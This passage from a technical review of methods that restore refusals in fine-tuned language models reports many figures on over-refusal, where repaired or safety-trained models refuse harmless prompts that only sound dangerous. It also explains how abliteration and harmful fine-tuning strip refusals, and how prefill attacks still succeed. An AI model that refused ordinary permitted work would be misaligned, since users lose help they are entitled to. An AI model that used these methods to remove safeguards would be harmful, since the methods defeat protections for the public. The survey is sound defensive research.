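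With λ = 0.5, the update in the worked example changes from (0.01, 0.10) to (0.005, 0.05). Both parts shrink by the same factor, so the method cannot remove harmful changes selectively. It can still help if, as the update shrinks, refusals recover faster than the new skill fades.

Farn and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning, medical dialogues, code and tool use, repeating each run with three random seeds. They chose λ for each fine-tuned model by performance on a validation set. The averaged models often had attack success rates close to the aligned model's, and their task scores were as good as or better than the fine-tuned model's. Averaging reduced the loss of safety at every size of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 they tried, from 1.5B to 9B. It also restored most of the ability to follow precise instructions that the Llama model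 had lost in fine-tuning.

All of this training data was harmless, and the tests used plain requests without jailbreaks. An update learned partly from harmful examples might need a much smaller λ, which would remove more of the skill. Farn and colleagues compared averaging only with dropout and weight decay, two standard training settings that limit overfitting, and neither helped much. Without a comparison to Safe LoRA, it is unclear whether choosing directions works better than shrinking the whole update. Averaging takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it before more elaborate methods.

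### Soft shrinkage in CSULoRA

*CSULoRA*, from May 2026, also uses V to sort the update's directions, but without a threshold. It avoids the problem with invertible matrices by building its projectors from only V's strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of the sum of V's squared singular values.

A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, and CSULoRA finds V's main directions on both sides. It then splits each update into four blocks. One block lies within the main directions for both inputs and outputs, two lie within them on only one side, and the last lies outside them on both. CSULoRA keeps the block that lies within both sets and multiplies each of the other three by

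1 / (1 + E / R)

where E is the block's energy, the sum of its squared entries. R is the energy of the block that CSULoRA keeps, plus 5% of the whole update's energy. A small block therefore stays nearly intact, and a block that dominates the update shrinks sharply.

This factor comes from minimising the distance to the original update plus a penalty on energy in the three less aligned blocks. The blocks are orthogonal, so each can be solved separately, without a search. The method then replaces the result with the nearest update that has the original LoRA rank.

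In the worked example, V's first direction holds 99% of its energy, so CSULoRA keeps only that direction. Suppose the column (0.01, 0.10) acts on the first input. The entry of 0.01 lies within the main directions on both the input and output sides, so it stays unchanged. The entry of 0.10 lies within them only on the input side. Its energy is 0.01, and R is 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0101 = 0.000605, so CSULoRA scales it by a factor of about 0.057. The repaired column is (0.01, 0.0057), compared with (0.005, 0.0005) under Safe LoRA. Since R is never below 5% of the total energy, no block can shrink by more than about 95%.

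The experiments used 19,000 examples of following precise instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The instruction score is the average of four accuracy measures on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions. Attack success is the share of AdvBench requests that did not get a recognisable refusal.

| Model and repair | Instruction score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, original | 73.6% | 2.7% |
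| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, original | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models. Llama kept 60% of its improvement in following instructions, and Gemma kept all of it. Safe LoRA did not restore Llama's refusals, but it worked well on Gemma, which again kept its full improvement. Deleting nearly all of the update would not have preserved that improvement, so the harmful changes in Gemma must have been largely separable from the useful ones, at least at the level of whole matrices.

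Safe LoRA may have failed on Llama because its threshold was too low. The tests used the default of 0.5, and at 0.35 so few matrices qualified that the model hardly differed from the unrepaired one. CSULoRA's main practical advantage is that it needs no such setting, although the 95% and 5% in its formulas also had to be chosen.

The evidence is thin, covering two small models, one random seed and one set of harmful requests. The refusal detector only looked for phrases, so it did not measure whether answers were harmful. Both repaired models also refused more AdvBench requests than the originals did, so a test of over-refusal would have been useful. Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA ignores the sign of a change, so it keeps any change within V's main directions even if that change reverses alignment training. The paper describes its subspace as only a proxy that may mix safety with other things the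 model learned.

### Projecting during training

All of these repairs start from a finished update, which may have combined harmful and useful changes in ways that no filter can separate. A user who controls the fine-tuning can restrict it from the beginning, and the model may then learn the task within the permitted directions. Of the methods that do this, *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to Safe LoRA. During training, it penalizes changes at right angles to the difference between the aligned and unaligned models, so the model can still move in those directions if doing so improves task performance enough to outweigh the penalty.

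GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, imposes a fixed restriction and doesn't use the alignment difference at all. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. They then build a projector P onto the directions that never occur in those inputs and train the layer as

W' + BAP

where W' is fixed. For any recorded harmful input x, Px is zero, so BAPx is zero whatever values B and A take. Suppose a layer has three inputs and the harmful prompts only ever produce inputs of the form (a, b, 0). P keeps only the third direction. An update row of (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) becomes (0, 0, 0.3), which has no effect on the harmful prompts but changes how the layer handles other text.

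GuardSpace also splits each weight matrix into components, ranks them by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts, and starts the LoRA matrices from the 128 that respond least instead of from zero. The table shows results on the same GSM8K data with 10% unsafe examples.

| Training method | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, unsafety | Qwen-2, GSM8K | Qwen-2, unsafety | Gemma-2, GSM8K | Gemma-2, unsafety |
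|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 23.8% | 56.0% | 66.4% | 30.0% | 69.8% | 50.0% |
| AsFT | 26.0% | 14.4% | 63.4% | 7.2% | 74.2% | 4.8% |
| GuardSpace | 28.0% | 3.6% | 65.4% | 3.2% | 70.2% | 2.8% |

GuardSpace kept unsafety scores near those of the original models and learned the task about as well as ordinary LoRA. Its advantage over AsFT grew with the amount of unsafe data. When a fifth of the Llama training examples were unsafe, the unsafety score was 20.8% with AsFT and 2.4% with GuardSpace.

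Nearly all of the safety came from the projector. The Llama model's unsafety score was 5.2% with the projector and ordinary starting values, but 52.0% with the special starting values and no projector, almost as high as with ordinary LoRA. The special starting values mainly improved accuracy.

The guarantee that harmful inputs produce unchanged outputs requires directions that never occur in the recorded inputs. There may be no such directions, since 520 prompts of ten tokens each would supply 5,200 inputs to a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Similarly, an invertible V leaves the exact Safe LoRA projector with nothing to remove. A practical version would have to treat rarely used directions as unused, which would make the protection approximate. The protection also has to extend to harmful prompts outside the sample. The unsafety score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled between 4% and 6%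 with more than 220.

Zhang and colleagues measured only task accuracy and unsafe answers, so over-refusal is untested here too. Their method also cannot repair a model that someone has already fine-tuned, unless the user still has the training data and is willing to retrain.

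## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

LSSF, Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all assume that a small set of weight directions, called a safety subspace, affects refusals and little else. If such directions exist, a user can protect or restore them without weakening the model's other skills. But if they also affect mathematics or coding, any filter that uses them to make the model safer will weaken some of those skills.

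The methods are based on different assumptions about which weight changes damage safety. LSSF corrects changes along its safety directions, while Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict changes outside the directions of the alignment difference (the aligned model's weights minus the base model's).

### Filtering useful and harmful updates

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested both ideas on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model, they used SVD to rank the directions in which alignment training had changed each weight matrix. If the columns of U are the k strongest directions, any later update splits into two parts:

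part inside = UUᵀ × update

part outside = (I − UUᵀ) × update

They then fully fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, and on a mixture that was 20% harmful. They added only one part of each update to the aligned model. They measured the resulting model's accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini grade its answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

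Shrinking a harmful update in any way makes it less harmful, so the experiment needed controls. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated it with directions picked at random from the alignment difference and with the main directions of a random matrix. The table shows the results of keeping only the part of each update that lies within a quarter of the possible directions. The GSM8K scores come from the mathematics updates and the harmfulness scores from the harmful ones. The random columns show results for the random matrix.

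| Model | GSM8K, aligned | GSM8K, full update | GSM8K, main quarter | GSM8K, random quarter | Harm, aligned | Harm, full update | Harm, main quarter | Harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
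| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

The main and random directions contained equal shares of each update's energy, so neither kind of training had concentrated its changes in the alignment directions. Yet compared with equally large changes in random directions, changes in the main directions made every model more harmful and four of the five better at mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that alignment training changes directions to which the model's behaviour is sensitive, whatever the model is learning.

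In Llama 2, keeping changes along the main quarter of the alignment directions preserved 36% of the rise in harmfulness, while keeping changes along a random quarter of directions preserved 10%. A filter that keeps changes along the alignment directions can therefore be worse than one that keeps changes along random directions, which is evidence against Safe LoRA's assumption.

In the table's three largest models, however, the main directions' advantage over random ones was proportionally greater for harmful learning than for mathematics. In Llama 2, for example, the main directions preserved 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30% for random directions. The GSM8K scores differ by only a point or so, too small a gap to settle the question, but some specialisation in safety remains possible.

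If harmful changes were concentrated in the main directions, removing those directions should help. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this on the updates from mixed data. As they removed more directions, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together. Removing the main directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

The scores for this experiment seem to come from keeping directions instead of removing them, since the scores rise with the number of directions and the caption describes a filter that keeps them. In Llama 2, the main quarter of directions and the random quarter gave identical results, 23% on GSM8K and 1.91 for harmfulness. In Qwen2.5 7B, both gave 75% on GSM8K, but harmfulness was 1.55 with the main quarter and 1.40 with the random one, which is another hint of specialisation in that model.

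Damage to general ability and over-refusal are both unlikely to explain these results. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point under every filter, and the models refused at most about 6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In the smallest Qwen model, filtering one layer at a time did not separate safety from mathematics in any of the ten layers tested.

### Measuring the overlap between updates

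Safety directions might not show up in the alignment difference, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates from alignment training and harmful fine-tuning with each other. Alignment training builds refusals and harmful fine-tuning destroys them, so if refusals had their own directions, the two updates should share them.

For each update, they took the fewest main directions that held a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are these directions for two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers, then

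overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. For random sets in d dimensions, the expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d. Suppose two updates in three dimensions have one main direction each, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their overlap is 0.6² = 0.36, barely above the chance value of 1/3.

Every pair of real updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. This may be because the useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the developers produced the alignment update by training the base model for much longer.

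That cannot explain a second result. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models on safe answers alone, to get a weight difference closer to pure safety. In these models, the strongest overlap was between the safety update and the later mathematics update, even though the two updates had different starting points. But this safety training lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned model scored 1.74, so the update cannot have contained much refusal behaviour. A separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, which used DPO for the safety training, showed the same pattern as the main experiments.

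The overlap measure can also miss a very small safety subspace. A single direction that controlled refusals might not appear among the main directions if it held only a tiny share of each update's energy.

### One direction that existing refusals need

Ma and colleagues found a safety direction in the weights by subtracting the weights of an abliterated copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from those of the original. Removing this direction sharply weakened the model's refusals but hardly affected its performance in mathematics or general knowledge.

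The subspace is so small because abliteration typically takes a refusal direction r and changes each weight matrix W to W − rrᵀW. Subtracting the edited matrix from the original gives rrᵀW, whose only output direction is r. In the five models that Ma and colleagues measured, the first singular value of the difference was 69 to 96 times the second. Removing r from the aligned model therefore mostly repeats the edit. The result confirms that the edit is precise, but it does not show that other kinds of training change refusals along the same direction.

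Updates for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law each had about 0.1% of their energy in the subspace, close to what chance would give in matrices with thousands of dimensions. An update trained on Alpaca had 3.4%. Merging it raised the attack success rate from 20% to 28%, and removing the overlapping part did not help.

Ma and colleagues also examined six public copies of the Qwen model with weakened refusals, five of which complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests. The weight differences between these five and the aligned model had 99%, 32%, 29%, 0.2% and 0.1% of their energy in the subspace. Merging the copy with 32% into the aligned model raised the attack success rate to 62%. Removing its overlap with the subspace lowered the rate to 42%, still twice the aligned model's original rate. A model can evidently lose its refusals in several ways, even if its existing refusals all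 need one direction.

### Safety training with LoRA

The way developers train a model for safety may matter as much as what users subtract from its weights. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues used either full fine-tuning or LoRA to train three aligned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. The training data included no ordinary instructions. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and accuracy on MMLU and a set of competition mathematics problems.

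| Model | Extra safety training | Attack success | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
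| Mistral 7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

LoRA gave most of the safety with a small fraction of the performance loss from full fine-tuning. Some of that loss was probably over-refusal, because the fully fine-tuned models scored below the 25% that guessing would get on MMLU, and Mou and colleagues noticed that these models often refused harmless instructions.

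They explain LoRA's advantage geometrically. If W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW the safety update, the layer's output for an input x is W₀x + ΔWx. When ΔW responds only to inputs at right angles to W₀'s main input directions, it doesn't change how the layer processes inputs along those directions. To measure this, they took the eight strongest input directions of W₀ and of ΔW and recorded the largest similarity between a direction from one and a direction from the other. In the matrices where this similarity was highest, it was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 after full fine-tuning.

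A similarity below 0.1 could arise by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the largest value among thousands of such pairs can easily be four times that. LoRA's safety updates may therefore be nearly at right angles to the main directions only because most directions are. The figure for full fine-tuning is more surprising because chance cannot explain it. It agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues, who also found that alignment differences from full training are entangled with general learning.

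General abilities also use more than eight of the thousands of input directions, so a low similarity doesn't guarantee that an update won't affect them. The benchmark scores are better evidence. LoRA updates for finance and code had higher similarities than the safety update and lowered Llama 3.1's general performance more, which suggests that safety is easier to add separately than some other skills.

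However, all three models already refused many harmful requests before this training. The LoRA training had to extend those refusals to jailbreaks, which may require a smaller and cleaner change than teaching a base model to refuse. The low similarity is therefore weak evidence about the chat vector, which contains all the weight changes from the original alignment training.

### Projecting safety vectors and moving along them

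Zhou and colleagues, who developed LSSF, argue that the safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general ability. When they projected the weight change from jailbreak training onto their chosen directions, the projected change kept the safety benefit without damaging other skills. The result also held for training with LoRA. That training lowered Llama 3.1's score on difficult reasoning tasks from 68% to 31%, but the projected change left it at 68% and still raised the rate of safe answers on a jailbreak test from 81% to 92%.

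This is strong evidence that a useful part of a safety update can be separated from a damaging part, but it doesn't show that the useful part contains only safety. A projection onto the same number of random directions would have been a valuable control, but Zhou and colleagues compared their method only with DARE, which does not select directions. They infer that the subspace is stable because directions from the aligned model can still repair fine-tuned models, but they did not compare the directions before and after fine-tuning.

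In the AsFT study, Yang and colleagues moved an aligned model's weights along either the alignment difference or an update from harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far they could go before the model's safety failed.

| Model | Distance along the alignment difference | Distance along the harmful update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
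| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The AsFT paper calls the safe region a "narrow safety basin", long in the alignment direction and narrow in the harmful one. Some of this large asymmetry is expected, because the harmful direction came from training that destroys refusals. Measuring the same distances along updates for harmless tasks would better show whether AsFT's penalty prevents harmful changes without blocking useful ones.

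Yang and colleagues also report that the harmful update was closer to a right angle with the alignment difference than a random direction was. The average cosine similarity, which is 0 at a right angle, was 0.0006 for the harmful update and 0.0085 for the random direction. But a random direction in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix should typically have a similarity of about 0.0002, so the higher value reported for the random baseline needs an explanation. The harmful update is nearly at right angles to the alignment difference, as almost any unrelated update would be.

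In another experiment, penalising changes perpendicular to the alignment difference made models safer, while penalising changes along it did not. But if nearly all of an update is perpendicular to that difference, the first penalty restricts nearly the whole update and the second restricts almost nothing. A fairer control would penalise the size of the whole update by the same amount.

The basin result and Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful updates stayed especially harmful inside the alignment directions can both hold, because Yang and colleagues moved the weights along one fixed difference, while a subspace contains every combination of its directions. Suppose the alignment difference changes two weights by (0.3, 0.4). Moving a little further along it may be safe, but the subspace covering both weights also includes (−0.3, −0.4), which would undo the alignment, and (0.3, −0.4),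 whose effect is unknown.

### Repair without a safety subspace

A repair does not necessarily need directions that carry only refusals. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, look for changes that make harmful text less likely while barely affecting the new task. The method became a journal article in 2026. It calculates

weight change = H⁻¹g

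where g is the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples, and H describes how sharply the error on useful examples curves in each direction. Dividing by the curvature makes the step small wherever a change would quickly damage the task. Suppose g is (1, 1) and the two curvatures are 10 and 0.1. The step is then (0.1, 10), almost entirely in the second weight. In practice, Bach and colleagues estimate H approximately, change only the LoRA weights and limit the size of the step.

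They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 everyday instructions and answers, then compared ways to restore their safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, followed by GSM8K scores.

| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, Safe LoRA | Unsafe, curvature method | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, curvature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
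| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | Not reported | 1.5% | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

The repair undid a little of what the models had learned from Dolly. In Qwen2.5, for instance, the average error on held-out Dolly examples rose from 1.2 to 1.4, compared with 3.6 before fine-tuning. The repaired Llama 3.1 also remained vulnerable when Bach and colleagues started its answers with four words or word pieces that did not belong to a refusal. These attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model. Bach and colleagues did not report over-refusal rates.

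They believe the method works because safety occupies a distinct region that fine-tuning preserves. As evidence, they calculated each model's error on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation between the errors before and after was 0.992 on harmful examples but only 0.056 on Dolly and −0.055 on Alpaca. The correlation on harmful examples was at least 0.77 for all six models.

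These correlations fit the finding by Guo and colleagues that the signal for refusing survives fine-tuning, but they don't establish that safety has a separate region in the weights. Training on Dolly directly changes how a model answers everyday instructions, and Alpaca contains similar instructions. Results on harmful examples may have changed less because those examples were further from the training data. A comparison with harmless text unrelated to Dolly could test this. A correlation can also stay near 1 even if every harmful answer becomes more likely by the same amount, which would make the model less safe.

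### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models to subtract. Because the alignment difference includes all of the chat training, its main directions probably affect more than refusals. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against filters built from the base model, such as the default version of Safe LoRA, than against a vector from an abliterated copy.

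The studies also test different things. Ma and colleagues asked whether a finished model needs a direction to refuse, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether later training would pass through certain directions. Both can be right, since refusing may depend on several steps inside the model, and fine-tuning may disrupt a different step from the one that uses a distinct direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusals in one fixed model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that carries only safety and survives further training.

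Evidence about later training matters more to someone repairing a model after ordinary fine-tuning, because that training caused the damage. This evidence favours methods that test how each change affects both refusals and task performance. It does not rule out projection, because a filter can work on average without separating safety perfectly, as CSULoRA did on two small models.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a safety subspace from the activations that harmful prompts produce inside the model, rather than from the alignment difference. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems share many of their main activation directions, so protecting this subspace could also restrict useful learning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as entangled in the original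 weights and rewrites the weights in a form meant to separate them.

The most informative next experiment would start with one aligned model and separately subtract the weights of its base model, a harmfully fine-tuned copy and an abliterated copy. Researchers could remove the main directions of each difference from the aligned model, then use the same directions to filter useful and harmful updates, with an equal number of random directions as a control. Until then, anyone who relies on a safety subspace should at least compare it with a random subspace of the same size.

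## Testing whether refusals came back and what was lost

After repairing a model, a user needs to know whether it refuses harmful requests again and can still do the task they trained it for. No single score measures both, and each of the usual scores can make a bad repair look good.

### Running the comparison

The basic test is to send the same prompts to the original aligned model, the fine-tuned model with weakened refusals, and the repaired model. When a chat vector is added to a base model trained on a new language, the test compares the developer's chat model with the adapted model before and after the addition.

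1. Divide the harmful prompts into two sets. Use one to choose the coefficient or threshold, and keep the other for the final test.
2. Send the final set to all three models with the same chat format, system prompt and sampling settings, and count the harmful answers.
3. Send harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and count the refusals.
4. Measure accuracy on the fine-tuning task and on general benchmarks, including one that requires written-out answers.
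5. Record the language of each answer, and count garbled or irrelevant answers separately from safe ones.
6. Repeat the harmful requests using attacks that adapt to each model.

Two ratios then summarise the repair. One is the share of lost safety recovered, the same measure as in the RESTA results. The other is the share of the task gain that the model kept:

gain kept = (repaired task score − original task score) / (fine-tuned task score − original task score)

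A repair should recover close to 100% of the lost safety and keep close to 100% of the task gain. Djuhera and colleagues report a case in which these two percentages differed widely. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on PubMedQA raised its task score from 55.2% to 72.6% and its unsafety score from 5.0% to 12.5%. RESTA recovered 89% of the lost safety but kept only 11% of the task gain. SafeMERGE recovered 59% and kept 98%. A version of SafeMERGE that used the TIES merging rule had the lowest unsafety score of all, 4.3%, but its task score was 55.2%, the same as the original model's.

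Djuhera and colleagues chose SafeMERGE's settings using the same harmful prompts they used for the final results, because these test sets have no separate part for tuning. When they chose the settings for one model again using 20% of the data and tested on the rest, the results hardly changed. This is reassuring for SafeMERGE, but it doesn't show that other methods are equally stable.

Using more prompts also makes the measured unsafety rate more precise. If a model's true rate is 10%, a test with 100 prompts will usually give a figure between 4% and 16%, while 400 prompts narrow the range to 7% to 13%. Comparing the models request by request makes better use of a small test, because it shows which requests only one of them handled safely.

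### Judging the answers

Searching for refusal phrases can misclassify an answer that apologises and then gives harmful instructions as a refusal. In a test of over-refusal, it can also count an evasive or broken reply as helpful because the reply contains no stock phrase. A phrase detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) marked fewer than 1% of answers as unsafe, missing most of the unsafe ones, and also missed most soft refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore uses two judge models from different families, which can also recognise partial help and answers that comply after a warning.

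Judges make mistakes as well, so researchers compare their labels with people's. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each mark 10% of answers as unsafe. They would agree on 82% of answers by chance, so raw agreement alone would make the judge look better than it is. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.72.

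Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand to check the two judges in SkillSafe-Bench, their benchmark for merged models. A classifier built for the HarmBench test set agreed with the human labels with a κ of 0.78, but Llama Guard 3 had a κ of only 0.42 because it marked too many answers as unsafe. Its attack success rates were 10 to 40 percentage points higher than the classifier's. Ma and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both judges marked the answer unsafe, and this rule had a κ of 0.66. On this small sample, the HarmBench classifier alone agreed with the human labels better than the combined rule did.

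Llama Guard 3 also produced the safety scores for SafeMERGE and LSSF. Zhou and colleagues chose it for LSSF because, they report, it gives fewer false positives than GPT-4. This and the earlier assessment may both be right, since they compare Llama Guard 3 with different judges on different answers. For SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues rescored the answers with another classifier, ShieldGemma, and every score in the main comparison stayed within 1.3 points of the original. This makes their ranking of methods more credible, though both classifiers could still differ from human judgments.

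A judge's errors can distort the comparison if they depend on how a model refuses. Overcounting harm equally in all three models has little effect. In *SARSteer* (2025), people and a judge model labelled 500 answers from models that take audio input. The judge wrongly marked 43 safe answers as unsafe, and all 43 began with a clear refusal, followed by harmless material such as an explanation of the danger. A repair that restores refusals with explanations could therefore score worse than one that restores one-sentence refusals.

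Judges are also weaker on some subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. Anyone repairing a financial or medical model should have people who know the field check some of the answers.

Language is another source of error. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, the judge's κ for unsafe answers was 0.92 in English and a still-high 0.82 in Chinese. Answers in languages with less training data are harder to judge, partly because they may not make sense. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gave judges a third label, "invalid". GPT-4o marked none of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's English answers invalid. Of the model's 311 Swahili answers, it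 marked 94 invalid, 129 unsafe and 88 safe. Unsafe answers made up 41% of all the Swahili answers but 59% of the valid ones. As in the Basque tests, a model's poor command of a language can be mistaken for safety. Refusals in the wrong language should also be counted separately, as the Chinese experiments with chat vectors showed.

A practical compromise is to use a judge model for the full test and have people label about 100 answers from each of the three models, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Comparing the two sets of labels would show whether the judge agrees with people more or less often on the repaired model than on the other two.

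### Over-refusal after a repair

Harmful and harmless requests often share words, so training a model to refuse harmful ones can make it refuse harmless ones too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests. But the refusal rate for harmless requests with alarming wording, such as "How to kill a python process" (stopping a computer program), rose above 20%.

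Lu and colleagues explain this by the similarity of the prompts' gradients. Training a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are, and this similarity was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful. Lu and colleagues did not test weight addition, but RESTA's safety vector comes from reversing training on harmful questions, so its effect could plausibly spread to similar-sounding questions in the same way.

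XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts with related wording. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports refusal rates for the two groups separately and uses GPT-4o to classify the answers, counting polite explanations that redirect the user as refusals. A model trained to give one fixed refusal turned down 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. A single combined rate would not show whether the model can tell the two groups apart.

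*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be becoming too easy for current models, so a harder set such as OR-Bench is worth adding. In *LLM-VA* (2026), the original Llama 3.1 8B refused 17% of harmless XSTest prompts but 48% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. A repaired model that refused half of the OR-Bench prompts would therefore be behaving normally for that family, so the original model's refusal rate is a better reference point than zero.

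The same experiments show that testing only harmful prompts can miss a rise in refusals of harmless ones. Pushing the model's activations towards refusal lowered its compliance with OR-Bench's harmful prompts from 3% to 0.2%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 49% on XSTest and 86% on OR-Bench. Safety training can have a similar effect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model. Both handled every directly stated harmful request safely, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% before the training.

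These interventions changed activations or retrained the model, so they show that the risk exists but not how often weight addition causes it. The clearest evidence on weight addition comes from Chhabra and colleagues, who found that SafeMERGE raised refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions by an average of 15 percentage points, while SPECTRA barely changed them. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Arithmetic* that subtracting the largest entries of a harmful weight difference, combined with adjusting activations while the model runs, reduced over-refusal. Because the method does both, the result does not isolate the effect of changing the weights.

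The papers that introduced RESTA, EnchTable, SafeMERGE, LSSF and MergeAlign did not measure over-refusal. This matters most where a repaired model became safer than the original aligned model. EnchTable lowered a medical model's average unsafety score to 0.3%, while the aligned Llama 3 model scored 3.0% on the same questions. Wu and colleagues measured only unsafe answers and task accuracy, so the model may have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more cautious. Accuracy on medical exam questions would not show which, because few of them sound like requests for harm.

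### When lost ability looks like safety

A model can appear safe because it is unable to write useful answers, including instructions for a crime. For example, the Llama 3.1 model that Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned for safety resisted almost every attack but scored far below chance on MMLU. Ma and colleagues therefore report a capability score beside every safety score and recommend comparing the safety of models with similar ability.

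Damage to a model's abilities can also make it look more dangerous. When Wu and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to a Llama 3 mathematics model, its GSM8K score fell from 77.8% to 3.6% and its unsafety score rose from 47.1% to 57.6%. RESTA lowered the unsafety score to 4.2%, but it also lowered GSM8K accuracy to 55.0%. Both repairs removed much of the model's mathematical skill, but someone who looked only at safety would call Safe LoRA a failure and RESTA a success.

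The choice of capability test affects which losses a user will notice. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one benchmark for each fine-tuning task and no separate test of general ability, so RESTA's small average loss on those benchmarks is weak evidence about other skills. A general test can also miss the loss of a new skill, as MMLU did when RESTA erased most of the gains in mathematics. A repaired model needs both kinds of test, and the task test should resemble the work users will give it.

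### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

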